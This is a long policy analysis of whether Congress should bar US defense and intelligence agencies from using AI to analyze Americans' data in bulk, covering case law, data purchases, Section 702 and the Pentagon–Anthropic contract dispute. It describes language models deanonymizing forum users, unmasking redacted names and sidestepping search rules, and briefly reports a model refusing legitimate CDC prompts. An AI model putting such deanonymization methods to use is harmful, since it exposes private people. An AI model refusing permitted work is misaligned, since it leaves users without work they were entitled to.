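# Should Congress Bar Defense and Intelligence Agencies from AI Mass Analysis of Americans' Data?

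## What may agencies do with Americans' data today, and what does AI change?

US defense and intelligence agencies hold large amounts of data about Americans, some of it bought and some gathered while spying on foreigners. The dispute is over whether Congress should bar them from using AI to analyze that data in bulk. Civil-liberties groups call such analysis mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon answers that the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass surveillance.

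The question reached Congress in 2026 through a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Most of what the two sides disagree about is older than that dispute and concerns how agencies get the data.

The 18 members of the US Intelligence Community do not all belong to the same department. The Department of Defense includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is independent, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is part of the Department of Justice. A rule written only for the Department of Defense therefore binds the NSA but not the FBI.

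Defense and intelligence agencies get data about Americans in three ways. They can compel a company to hand it over, buy it, or pick it up while targeting someone abroad.

### Compelled production

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which generally means that police need a warrant from a judge in a criminal investigation. For decades, it did not protect records held by companies. In cases about bank records (1976) and dialed phone numbers (1979), the Supreme Court reasoned that a customer who gives information to a business takes the risk that the business will pass it on, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The NSA later used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which showed the numbers at both ends of each call and when it began and ended. After the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed the program, Congress reformed it and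 then shut it down.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set the first major limit on the doctrine. Police had traced a suspect through records of the cell towers his phone had used, and the Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. The Court reasoned that a phone goes wherever its owner goes, including into doctors' offices and political headquarters. The records also show past movements, and they cover everyone, whether or not the police suspect them. The Court did not decide whether obtaining less than a week of records is a search.

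The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) on June 29, 2026. After a credit union in Virginia was robbed, police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. They narrowed the list in stages to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. Six justices disagreed and held that obtaining the data was a search. Location History could place a phone within about 20 meters, about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day for the tower records in *Carpenter*. The short window did not reassure the majority, because officials could pick any two hours from a full record of the phone's movements. The Court did not decide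 whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the lower court.

### Purchase

Neither ruling concerned an agency buying data. Commercially available information (CAI) is data that anyone, including the government, can buy. Senator Ron Wyden (2024) wrote to the Director of National Intelligence that app developers collect location data from phones and sell it to data brokers, who resell it to defense contractors, who resell it to the government.

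In a January 2021 memo, the DIA argued that it needs no warrant to buy Americans' phone location data. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data by Buying It* (2021) reports that the agency read *Carpenter* as covering location data about specific individuals, and therefore as not applying to data bought in bulk. The agency also relied on the justices' statement that they were not considering "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security," which is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*.

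Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, made a broader argument in a December 2023 letter that Wyden released. Moultrie wrote that he knew of no law or ruling that requires a court order for data equally available to foreign adversaries, companies and private persons. This is probably the best argument for the purchase exception, since it would be odd if a foreign spy service could buy American phone locations through a front company and the DIA could not. The argument is slightly weaker than it first appears, because the Fourth Amendment has always restricted the government in ways that it does not restrict private persons.

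ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sketched further theories without endorsing them. Intelligence work might be a "special need" exempt from the usual warrant rule. The broker might consent to the sale on the customer's behalf, as one housemate can let the police in while the other is out. Or the third-party doctrine might still govern data that differs enough from cell-tower records.

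After *Chatrie*, the DIA's distinction between individual and bulk data looks weak, because the Virginia police in that case had no suspect and began with everyone near a building. Reliance on the third-party doctrine also looks weak, at least for phone location. But the opinion does not address the arguments from national security or from the seller's consent. Its wording also gives each side some support on purchases, which involve access but no demand. In one passage, police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information"; in another, the government conducts a search when it "accesses" it.

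Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, concede that the Court did not explicitly address data brokers. They argue that payment should make no difference once the Court has said that people do not share their data merely by using their phones. FPRI's *The Intelligence Community and Open Source Information in the Digital Age* (2021), written when *Carpenter* was the leading case, argued that the decision does not fairly extend to purchases. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that most government bodies that have considered the matter agree that buying data is a valid way around the warrant rule, though some do not. Courts may take years to settle the question, because agencies buy in secret and people can hardly sue over purchases they do not know about.

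### What the military has bought

The public record is incomplete. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that the US military's Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency, had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, along with data from other consumer apps. The law-review article *A Fourth Amendment Loophole?* reports that the Command has admitted using this type of data.

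In a January 2021 memo, the DIA said it funded another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. The DIA moved the American data points into a separate database, which analysts could search only with approval from the DIA's lawyers, oversight office and leadership. They had received that approval five times in two and a half years.

In the letters that Wyden released, the Pentagon acknowledged that its components buy location data from phones in the United States. They also buy "netflow", which records which internet addresses communicated with each other but not what they sent, and some of this traffic is wholly domestic. The NSA buys domestic netflow too, but in a letter that Techdirt's *Well, That's Everyone* quotes, it denied buying location data from phones known to be in the United States. The largest reported purchase is access to a database of global internet traffic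 that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Just Security reports that several military branches have bought access to this database, which includes some people's browsing history and the contents of some communications.

Five searches in thirty months is a small number, as defenders of the DIA can fairly point out, but it covers one database at one agency some years ago, and even the government has had trouble saying how typical it is. When officials tried in early 2021 to list what the 18 agencies buy, the effort "did not return comprehensive and reliable results", according to ODNI's advisers. The same advisers had no doubt that the data is useful. They cited NSA analysts who combined commercial records with intercepted signals to trace the servers behind a hacking operation and found 49 more internet addresses.

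### Incidental collection

The remaining route is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA targets particular foreigners and organizations abroad, using a "selector" such as an email address or phone number for each. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets. When an American writes to a target, the NSA also gets the American's message, which officials call incidental collection.

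The Section 702 program had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications were collected along with those of the targets. The FBI has run millions of searches for information about Americans in databases that hold this material. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 during a fight over its renewal, but the program continued under the court's earlier approvals.

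Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that sets the main rules for intelligence work outside such statutes, goes further by permitting agencies to collect data in bulk overseas, without any selector. Under a program called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Those would have included American tourists' calls home. No court supervises this collection. A Just Security article by a Brennan Center employee estimates that the volume collected under the order is almost certainly far larger than under Section 702. The Brennan Center campaigns for reform, and the government publishes no figures to check the estimate against.

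The agencies mostly buy metadata, meaning records about communications and movements. Incidental collection brings in what people wrote and said, and language models make the most difference with that kind of material.

### What language models add

Agencies combined data long before today's AI models existed. Platforms such as Palantir's Gotham link records across datasets by shared identifiers, such as names or phone numbers, and the linked records reveal a person's routines and contacts. Removing names from the data never gave much protection. New York Times reporters once obtained 50 billion location points from the phones of more than 12 million people. ODNI's advisers noted that the reporters needed only minutes to start identifying the phones' owners, so AI mainly saves labor in analyzing phone locations.

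With older tools, an analyst had to sort text into categories before analyzing it. A language model can take ten years of unsorted forum posts and list facts about the person who wrote them, such as that they are a nurse, grew up in Ohio and have twins.

Such a list can be enough to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, handles and links, then gave the remaining text to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4, so a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million at the same rate. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews published by Anthropic, though the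 researchers checked those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of an agency with its own databases. The system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, without searching the web. A model first summarized each person's posts as a short biography. Software then converted each biography into a list of numbers, with similar biographies getting similar numbers, and used them to find the 100 closest candidates for each profile. One model picked the most likely candidate, and a stronger model checked the pick and gave it a confidence score. The system made no guess if the score was below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymized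 Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

These rates can't be applied to the general public, because every profile had a true match somewhere in the pool and people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for this reason. When they split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to rejoin them, the system found only 2.8% of matches at the same 99% standard. At a looser standard of 90%, it found 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more, so how much a person has written seems to matter a lot.

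The share of people found falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, again at the 90% standard, it fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. Extending the curve to 100 million candidates gives about 27%, but that is far beyond any pool the team tested.

According to the paper, the models relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. The higher cost had protected most people, because nobody was going to spend hours unmasking an ordinary forum user. At a few dollars per person, somebody might. The similarity to human investigators therefore gives less support than it might seem to those who see no need for a new law.

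The same methods can yield opinions as well as names. Just Security cites studies in which models accurately inferred political ideology from text that did not disclose it. An analyst can also start with a trait and ask for everyone who has it, without entering anyone's name. A language model matches on meaning, so it can find someone who is organizing a protest but never used the word, whom a keyword search for "protest" would miss. Just Security gives hypothetical examples of such questions, including who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organize an anti-abortion rally.

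Those examples are hypothetical, and the answers would be harder to trust than a matched identity, which a researcher can check against a LinkedIn page. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

### Errors at scale

Even a very accurate tool can flag mostly the wrong people when its targets are a tiny share of the population. As a hypothetical example, if an agency screens 250 million American adults, 1 in 100,000 of them is a real target, for a total of 2,500. If the tool catches 99% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 2,475 real targets and about 2.5 million other people, so roughly 1 flag in 1,000 will be right. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 for even half the flags to be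 right.

An intelligence officer would reply that a flag is only a lead, and that somebody checks it before anything happens. If that check were as accurate as the first test and its errors were wholly independent, it would cut the list to about 27,000 names, about 1 in 11 of them correctly flagged. But a second look at the same data will tend to repeat the first mistake. An analyst may also fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one, and the person flagged may land on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

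The starting pool matters more than the second test. If the agency runs the same tool on a group in which 1 person in 100 is a real target, perhaps people already in contact with a known plotter, half of the flags are right. This is a practical reason, apart from privacy, to require an individualized legal basis, meaning a stated legal reason for looking at a particular person, before the search begins.

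## Can AI companies set the limit through their contracts?

An agency that uses a company's AI normally accepts its terms of use, so the company can try to forbid mass analysis even where Congress has not. Anthropic tried this. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the Pentagon's work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

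The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under that language, a vendor may not forbid a use that the law permits.

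### What Anthropic refused

The disagreement over surveillance seems to have been narrower than the phrase "mass surveillance" suggests. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but would not allow its use to collect and analyze unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon answered the reporters' requests for comment.

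If the report is right, Anthropic did not draw its line by how private the material is. The act includes Section 702, which brings in the contents of Americans' messages, while purchased data is mostly metadata. Anthropic may have drawn the line there because a court has some oversight of Section 702 but none of purchases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for the surveillance limit. In a statement on February 26, he wrote that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. The other reason, which came up in the negotiations, was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This second argument gets weaker as models become more reliable, but the first gets stronger because a more capable model draws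 a fuller picture from the same data.

### How the talks collapsed

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The government did not dispute this account in court. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

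Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as a necessity.

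Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

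### The lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing it.

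The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority read the 2018 law in its case as covering manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In its view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI safety.

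Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law requires intentional subversion and deceit, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and that openly enforcing a contract restriction is neither. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon's exclusion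 of Claude stands, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider federal ban.

Neither case can restore the surveillance limit. Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, so even if Anthropic won completely, it could compete for contracts but the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been moving to other vendors. Constantin (2026) reported on September 10, in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that the Pentagon's technology chief said 90% of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to move the rest by October.

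The break has not been total. Lin's order cites April news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI removed the blanket ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024. In February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Two of them match the limits the Pentagon had just rejected. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks why the Pentagon would accept limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

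The terms that OpenAI first published require any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. They bar "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but add the phrase "as consistent with these authorities". The NSA recorded the Bahamas' phone calls under one of those authorities, Executive Order 12333. A ban that depends on existing law forbids little that the law doesn't already forbid, which makes it hard to distinguish from "any lawful use".

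On March 2, OpenAI published further terms that bar its model from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, and that the ban covers "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This addition is significant because Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over commercial data. On a plain reading, an officer could not buy a particular American's location history and use OpenAI's model to trace that person's movements.

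The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a problem with bulk data because an agency that buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreigners can call the Americans in it incidental. Laperruque cites Special Operations Command's purchase of a Muslim prayer app's location data. If only 1% of the app's 98 million users were American, the military would have obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

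The March terms also open with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws". This might only mean that the parties think the law already requires the ban, or it might limit the ban to what the law already prohibits. If it limits the ban, the contract does not forbid analyzing purchased data when the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that doing so is lawful.

The word "surveillance" may also be read narrowly. Laperruque writes that the government has long used it to mean only collecting data, which excludes searching a database for an American. OpenAI could fairly respond that the contract also mentions the "use" of commercial data, which suggests a broader meaning. But if an agency already held a large set of browsing records and asked a model to profile everyone who visited certain message boards, OpenAI could call this monitoring through the use of commercial data, while the Pentagon could call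 it analysis of data it already has. OpenAI has not indicated that the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring".

The March terms also exclude the military's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA and the DIA, from the contract. This is a stronger limit than the disputed adjectives, because it is fairly easy to tell whether the NSA has an account. But it does not stop another part of the Pentagon from running a search at the NSA's request, and Laperruque asks what happens in joint task forces that include intelligence staff. The exclusion also might not have covered Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data. OpenAI could later agree to drop the exclusion, and in the meantime the NSA can get a model from another company.

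### The other vendors

Google has loosened its rules too. In February 2025, it deleted a pledge in its AI principles not to build technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google made a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, and in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies. Hegseth's January instruction covers all of the department's AI contracts, so a vendor that wants a stricter limit needs an exception or wording that the Pentagon regards as no stricter than the law.

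In March, Wyden asked Amodei and the heads of three rival companies whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyze commercial data such as phone locations and browsing records. That is a better question than whether a company opposes mass surveillance, since nearly everyone in this dispute claims to oppose it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal".

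### Who would notice a violation?

Even if a company gets the contract terms it wants, it has to detect violations to enforce them, and Anthropic probably could not have detected them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude built for national-security work records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. An analyst could have used Claude to analyze a purchased database of Americans' movements, and Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it, though telling it might be a crime if the work was on a classified network.

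A vendor can also ask how its technology was used, but Anthropic's questions were held against it. After the US military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, the company reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology. Michael's memo cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as one reason to distrust the company. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Other vendors will have noticed that questions to a contractor can be cited in a memo about national-security risk.

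OpenAI says that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight. Still, OpenAI would need to show what its staff can see on a classified system before outsiders could believe its claim.

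A vendor that discovers a violation can complain, sue or stop supplying new models. Americans whose data is analyzed have even less recourse, because they are not parties to the contract and generally could not sue to enforce it.

A company could instead train the model to refuse, which would work without anyone monitoring its use. But this can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is another obstacle. Anthropic had argued that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and Lin found this undisputed. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that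 remain trapped in amber." The majority counted Anthropic's power over future versions as part of the risk.

Vendors therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon is keeping to a limit that exists only in a contract. They could build the limit into the model, but a court ruling makes it easier for the Pentagon to treat vendors that do so as a supply-chain risk.

Even an enforceable limit applies only to the company that insists on it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors, and how quickly the Pentagon moved away from Claude supports his claim. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some months of disruption and kept one model out of one kind of work. The refusal may have had more effect indirectly. OpenAI added its clause on commercial data within days of the collapse, while the dispute was still front-page news, and members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

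### Should a vendor have a say at all?

The Pentagon's objection is about who should decide. Voters choose the President and Congress, who answer for how the military behaves, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a calmer version of the argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work.

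Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor. By its account, it was declining, with advance notice, to sell a product for two purposes, as suppliers often do. This reply works well for a fixed limit but less well for exceptions. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but requiring an officer to phone a company for permission during an operation is close to what Hegseth was complaining about.

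OpenAI accepted that the law sets the boundary and wrote some of that law into its contract. It said it hoped Anthropic and other companies would consider the same terms. This approach avoids the charge of a corporate veto, but it leaves the company relying on the government's reading of the law, which can be both secret and wrong. In 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos claiming that the government could legally carry out dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them. A vendor bound to "any lawful use" at that time would have had little basis in its contract for refusing to help.

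Congress has made no considered choice to allow the bulk analysis of purchased data, so in practice "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive branch's own lawyers. The democratic argument would be very strong if Congress had made that choice. Its absence weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, but it does not make a company the right body to decide. Even civil-liberties advocates who support Anthropic treat its limits as a substitute for legislation. ACLU and CDT (2026), two privacy groups, told the D.C. Circuit that such limits are critical because existing law does not protect people from this kind of surveillance. Laperruque, of CDT, would rather settle the matter in public than in "opaque contract provisions" between technology companies and the government.

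## Are existing law and internal rules enough?

Pentagon officials say the country already has the surveillance limits it needs. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in February 2026, "We have a robust set of laws about surveillance in this country." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* also quotes him saying "we've always complied" with them. Michael said new policy should come from Congress, the president and the agencies, and that letting a company add its own would be undemocratic.

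That last point counts against Anthropic but not against a statute, since Congress is one of the bodies Michael named. Officials who want to keep the law as it is need other reasons, and there are some good ones.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Data about foreign targets is mixed in with Americans' data. A hacker abroad may rent a server in Virginia, and a foreign agent may carry an American phone. Analysts often can't tell which records belong to Americans without looking at them, so a rule against analyzing any dataset that contains Americans' records would rule out most large datasets. A badly drafted ban could have stopped the NSA analysts who used commercial records to trace the servers behind a hacking operation.

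Adversaries can buy the same data, as Ronald Moultrie pointed out in his 2023 letter to Wyden, and a ban on American agencies would not take it off the market. The ban might make it harder for the Pentagon to learn what a foreign spy service can find out about American troops from their phones, because the simplest way to check is to buy the data and examine it.

Statutes also go out of date. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 treated messages differently depending on whether they traveled by wire or radio. By 2007, much foreign internet traffic was passing through cables in the United States, and intelligence officials told Congress they needed court orders to intercept messages between foreigners. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to fix this. A law written around today's AI models might age faster. Agencies can revise their own rules more quickly, and the White House's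 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, tells them to review their AI guidance every year.

The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level of command. The chain of command ends with an elected president, which officials see as the proper form of accountability for a military. Michael said in an interview that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing," according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*.

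### What the law already forbids

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell calls mass surveillance of Americans illegal, which is true of some methods. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, notes that the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 prohibited bulk collection of domestic data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so the NSA can no longer make phone companies hand over everyone's call records. Scott, who works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that buying data in bulk undermines that prohibition. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that Congress banned one method and has since considered, but not passed, a ban on purchases.

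Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, and that some widely unpopular uses may be fully legal. Michael's description of the dispute supports this. He said on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" with its model, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. The outlet is partisan, but it quotes Michael directly. He seems to regard the bulk collection of "public information" as a legitimate activity that Anthropic was obstructing, while civil-liberties groups regard it as the mass surveillance that Parnell says is illegal.

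This part of the disagreement is about the definition of "surveillance," as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) noted on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Evidence cannot settle which side is using the word correctly, so it is more useful to ask whether the law allows a particular act, such as running a language model over the purchased browsing records of a million Americans to identify their political views. No statute clearly forbids that, and the courts have not decided whether the Constitution does.

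The two sides also disagree about what the Pentagon in fact intends. In a March 2026 Guardian article, *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, the ACLU lawyers Gorski and Toomey wrote that the military wants to use AI to "supercharge surveillance against Americans." Parnell denies it. The best public evidence for Gorski and Toomey's claim is the New York Times report that the talks with Anthropic failed over the analysis of bulk commercial data. But the Pentagon was resisting vendor limits of every kind, so its refusal to give up this option does not show that it planned to use it. Gorski and Toomey make a stronger argument when they say that AI surveillance systems could easily be turned against Americans and that Congress needs to act, because that argument requires only that the option exists.

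Michael's claim that the department has "always complied" is too strong. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the NSA's phone-records program went beyond what Congress had authorized. The government's lawyers had read a power to obtain "relevant" records as covering nearly everyone's, and the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence had repeatedly accepted that reading. Officials can sincerely follow the law as their lawyers explain it and still do things that few members of the public would have guessed were allowed.

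### The rules for handling Americans' data

Where no statute applies, the Pentagon relies on procedures it wrote under Executive Order 12333. These procedures let its intelligence agencies collect information for many foreign-intelligence purposes, including tracking terrorists and drug traffickers, but restrict how the agencies handle any information they collect about Americans. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues in Just Security that language models weaken these restrictions.

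One restriction is that agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, but they can keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorized intelligence need. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, far more than one official could read carefully. Analysts might also mark more material as worth keeping, expecting that a model will someday find a connection in it.

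Another restriction is masking, which replaces an American's name in intelligence reports with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must send a request to the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records its decision. Given enough of the surrounding reports, a model may be able to infer the name without any request. This is plausible because, in experiments by Lermen and colleagues, a model identified some scientists from redacted interviews.

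Rules on searching have the same weakness. Under Section 702, they apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, but a model can search by meaning without either. The rules for data collected under Executive Order 12333 are looser still. When the FBI searches that data for Americans, it has no specific rules, only a general requirement that its activities have a "valid purpose" and comply with the law.

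Officials could reasonably reply that software can also help enforce the rules. An agency can log every prompt, use a second model to catch results that reveal an American's identity, and delete old records automatically. Patel describes what a model could do under the current rules, but does not show that any agency has used one this way. The government has not disclosed what technical safeguards, if any, it has adopted, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Patel's proposed remedy fits the problem fairly well: Congress should at least make agencies show that the rules on retention, masking and searches still work when analysts use these models.

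A 2024 framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercially available information, which includes data that agencies buy. A dataset is sensitive if it has a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a minimal amount of information about their activities that establishes a "pattern of life" over an extended period. As Just Security explains, each agency decides whether its own purchases meet these tests and which protections to apply, such as restricting access, requiring written approval or deleting Americans' information.

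If Americans made up 1% of the prayer-app data that the military bought, lawyers could disagree about whether that was substantial, since 1% is a small share but nearly a million people. The "pattern of life" test depends on an extended period, so it may miss data as brief as the two hours of phone locations in *Chatrie*. A dataset that reveals nobody's routine by itself may also reveal people's routines once a model has combined it with several others.

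Some of this vagueness is defensible. A fixed number would be arbitrary, since a list of 500 people who visited a psychiatric clinic is more sensitive than a million names and addresses from a phone book. Many other legal standards are vague too, including the Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable" searches. But an agency applies the framework in private to data it wants, whereas a judge applying the Fourth Amendment has no use for the data and usually has to give reasons in public.

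The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) concludes that these rules do not meaningfully restrict the military's purchases, and nothing public shows that they have blocked one. Internal rules can still restrain an agency that is willing to limit itself. The DIA rarely searched American phone locations under its own approval process, which was older than the framework, but it could have changed that process at any time.

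### From Biden's AI memorandum to Trump's

President Biden issued the first detailed rules for AI in national security in October 2024. They consisted of a memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned some uses, including profiling or tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also listed "high-impact" uses and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

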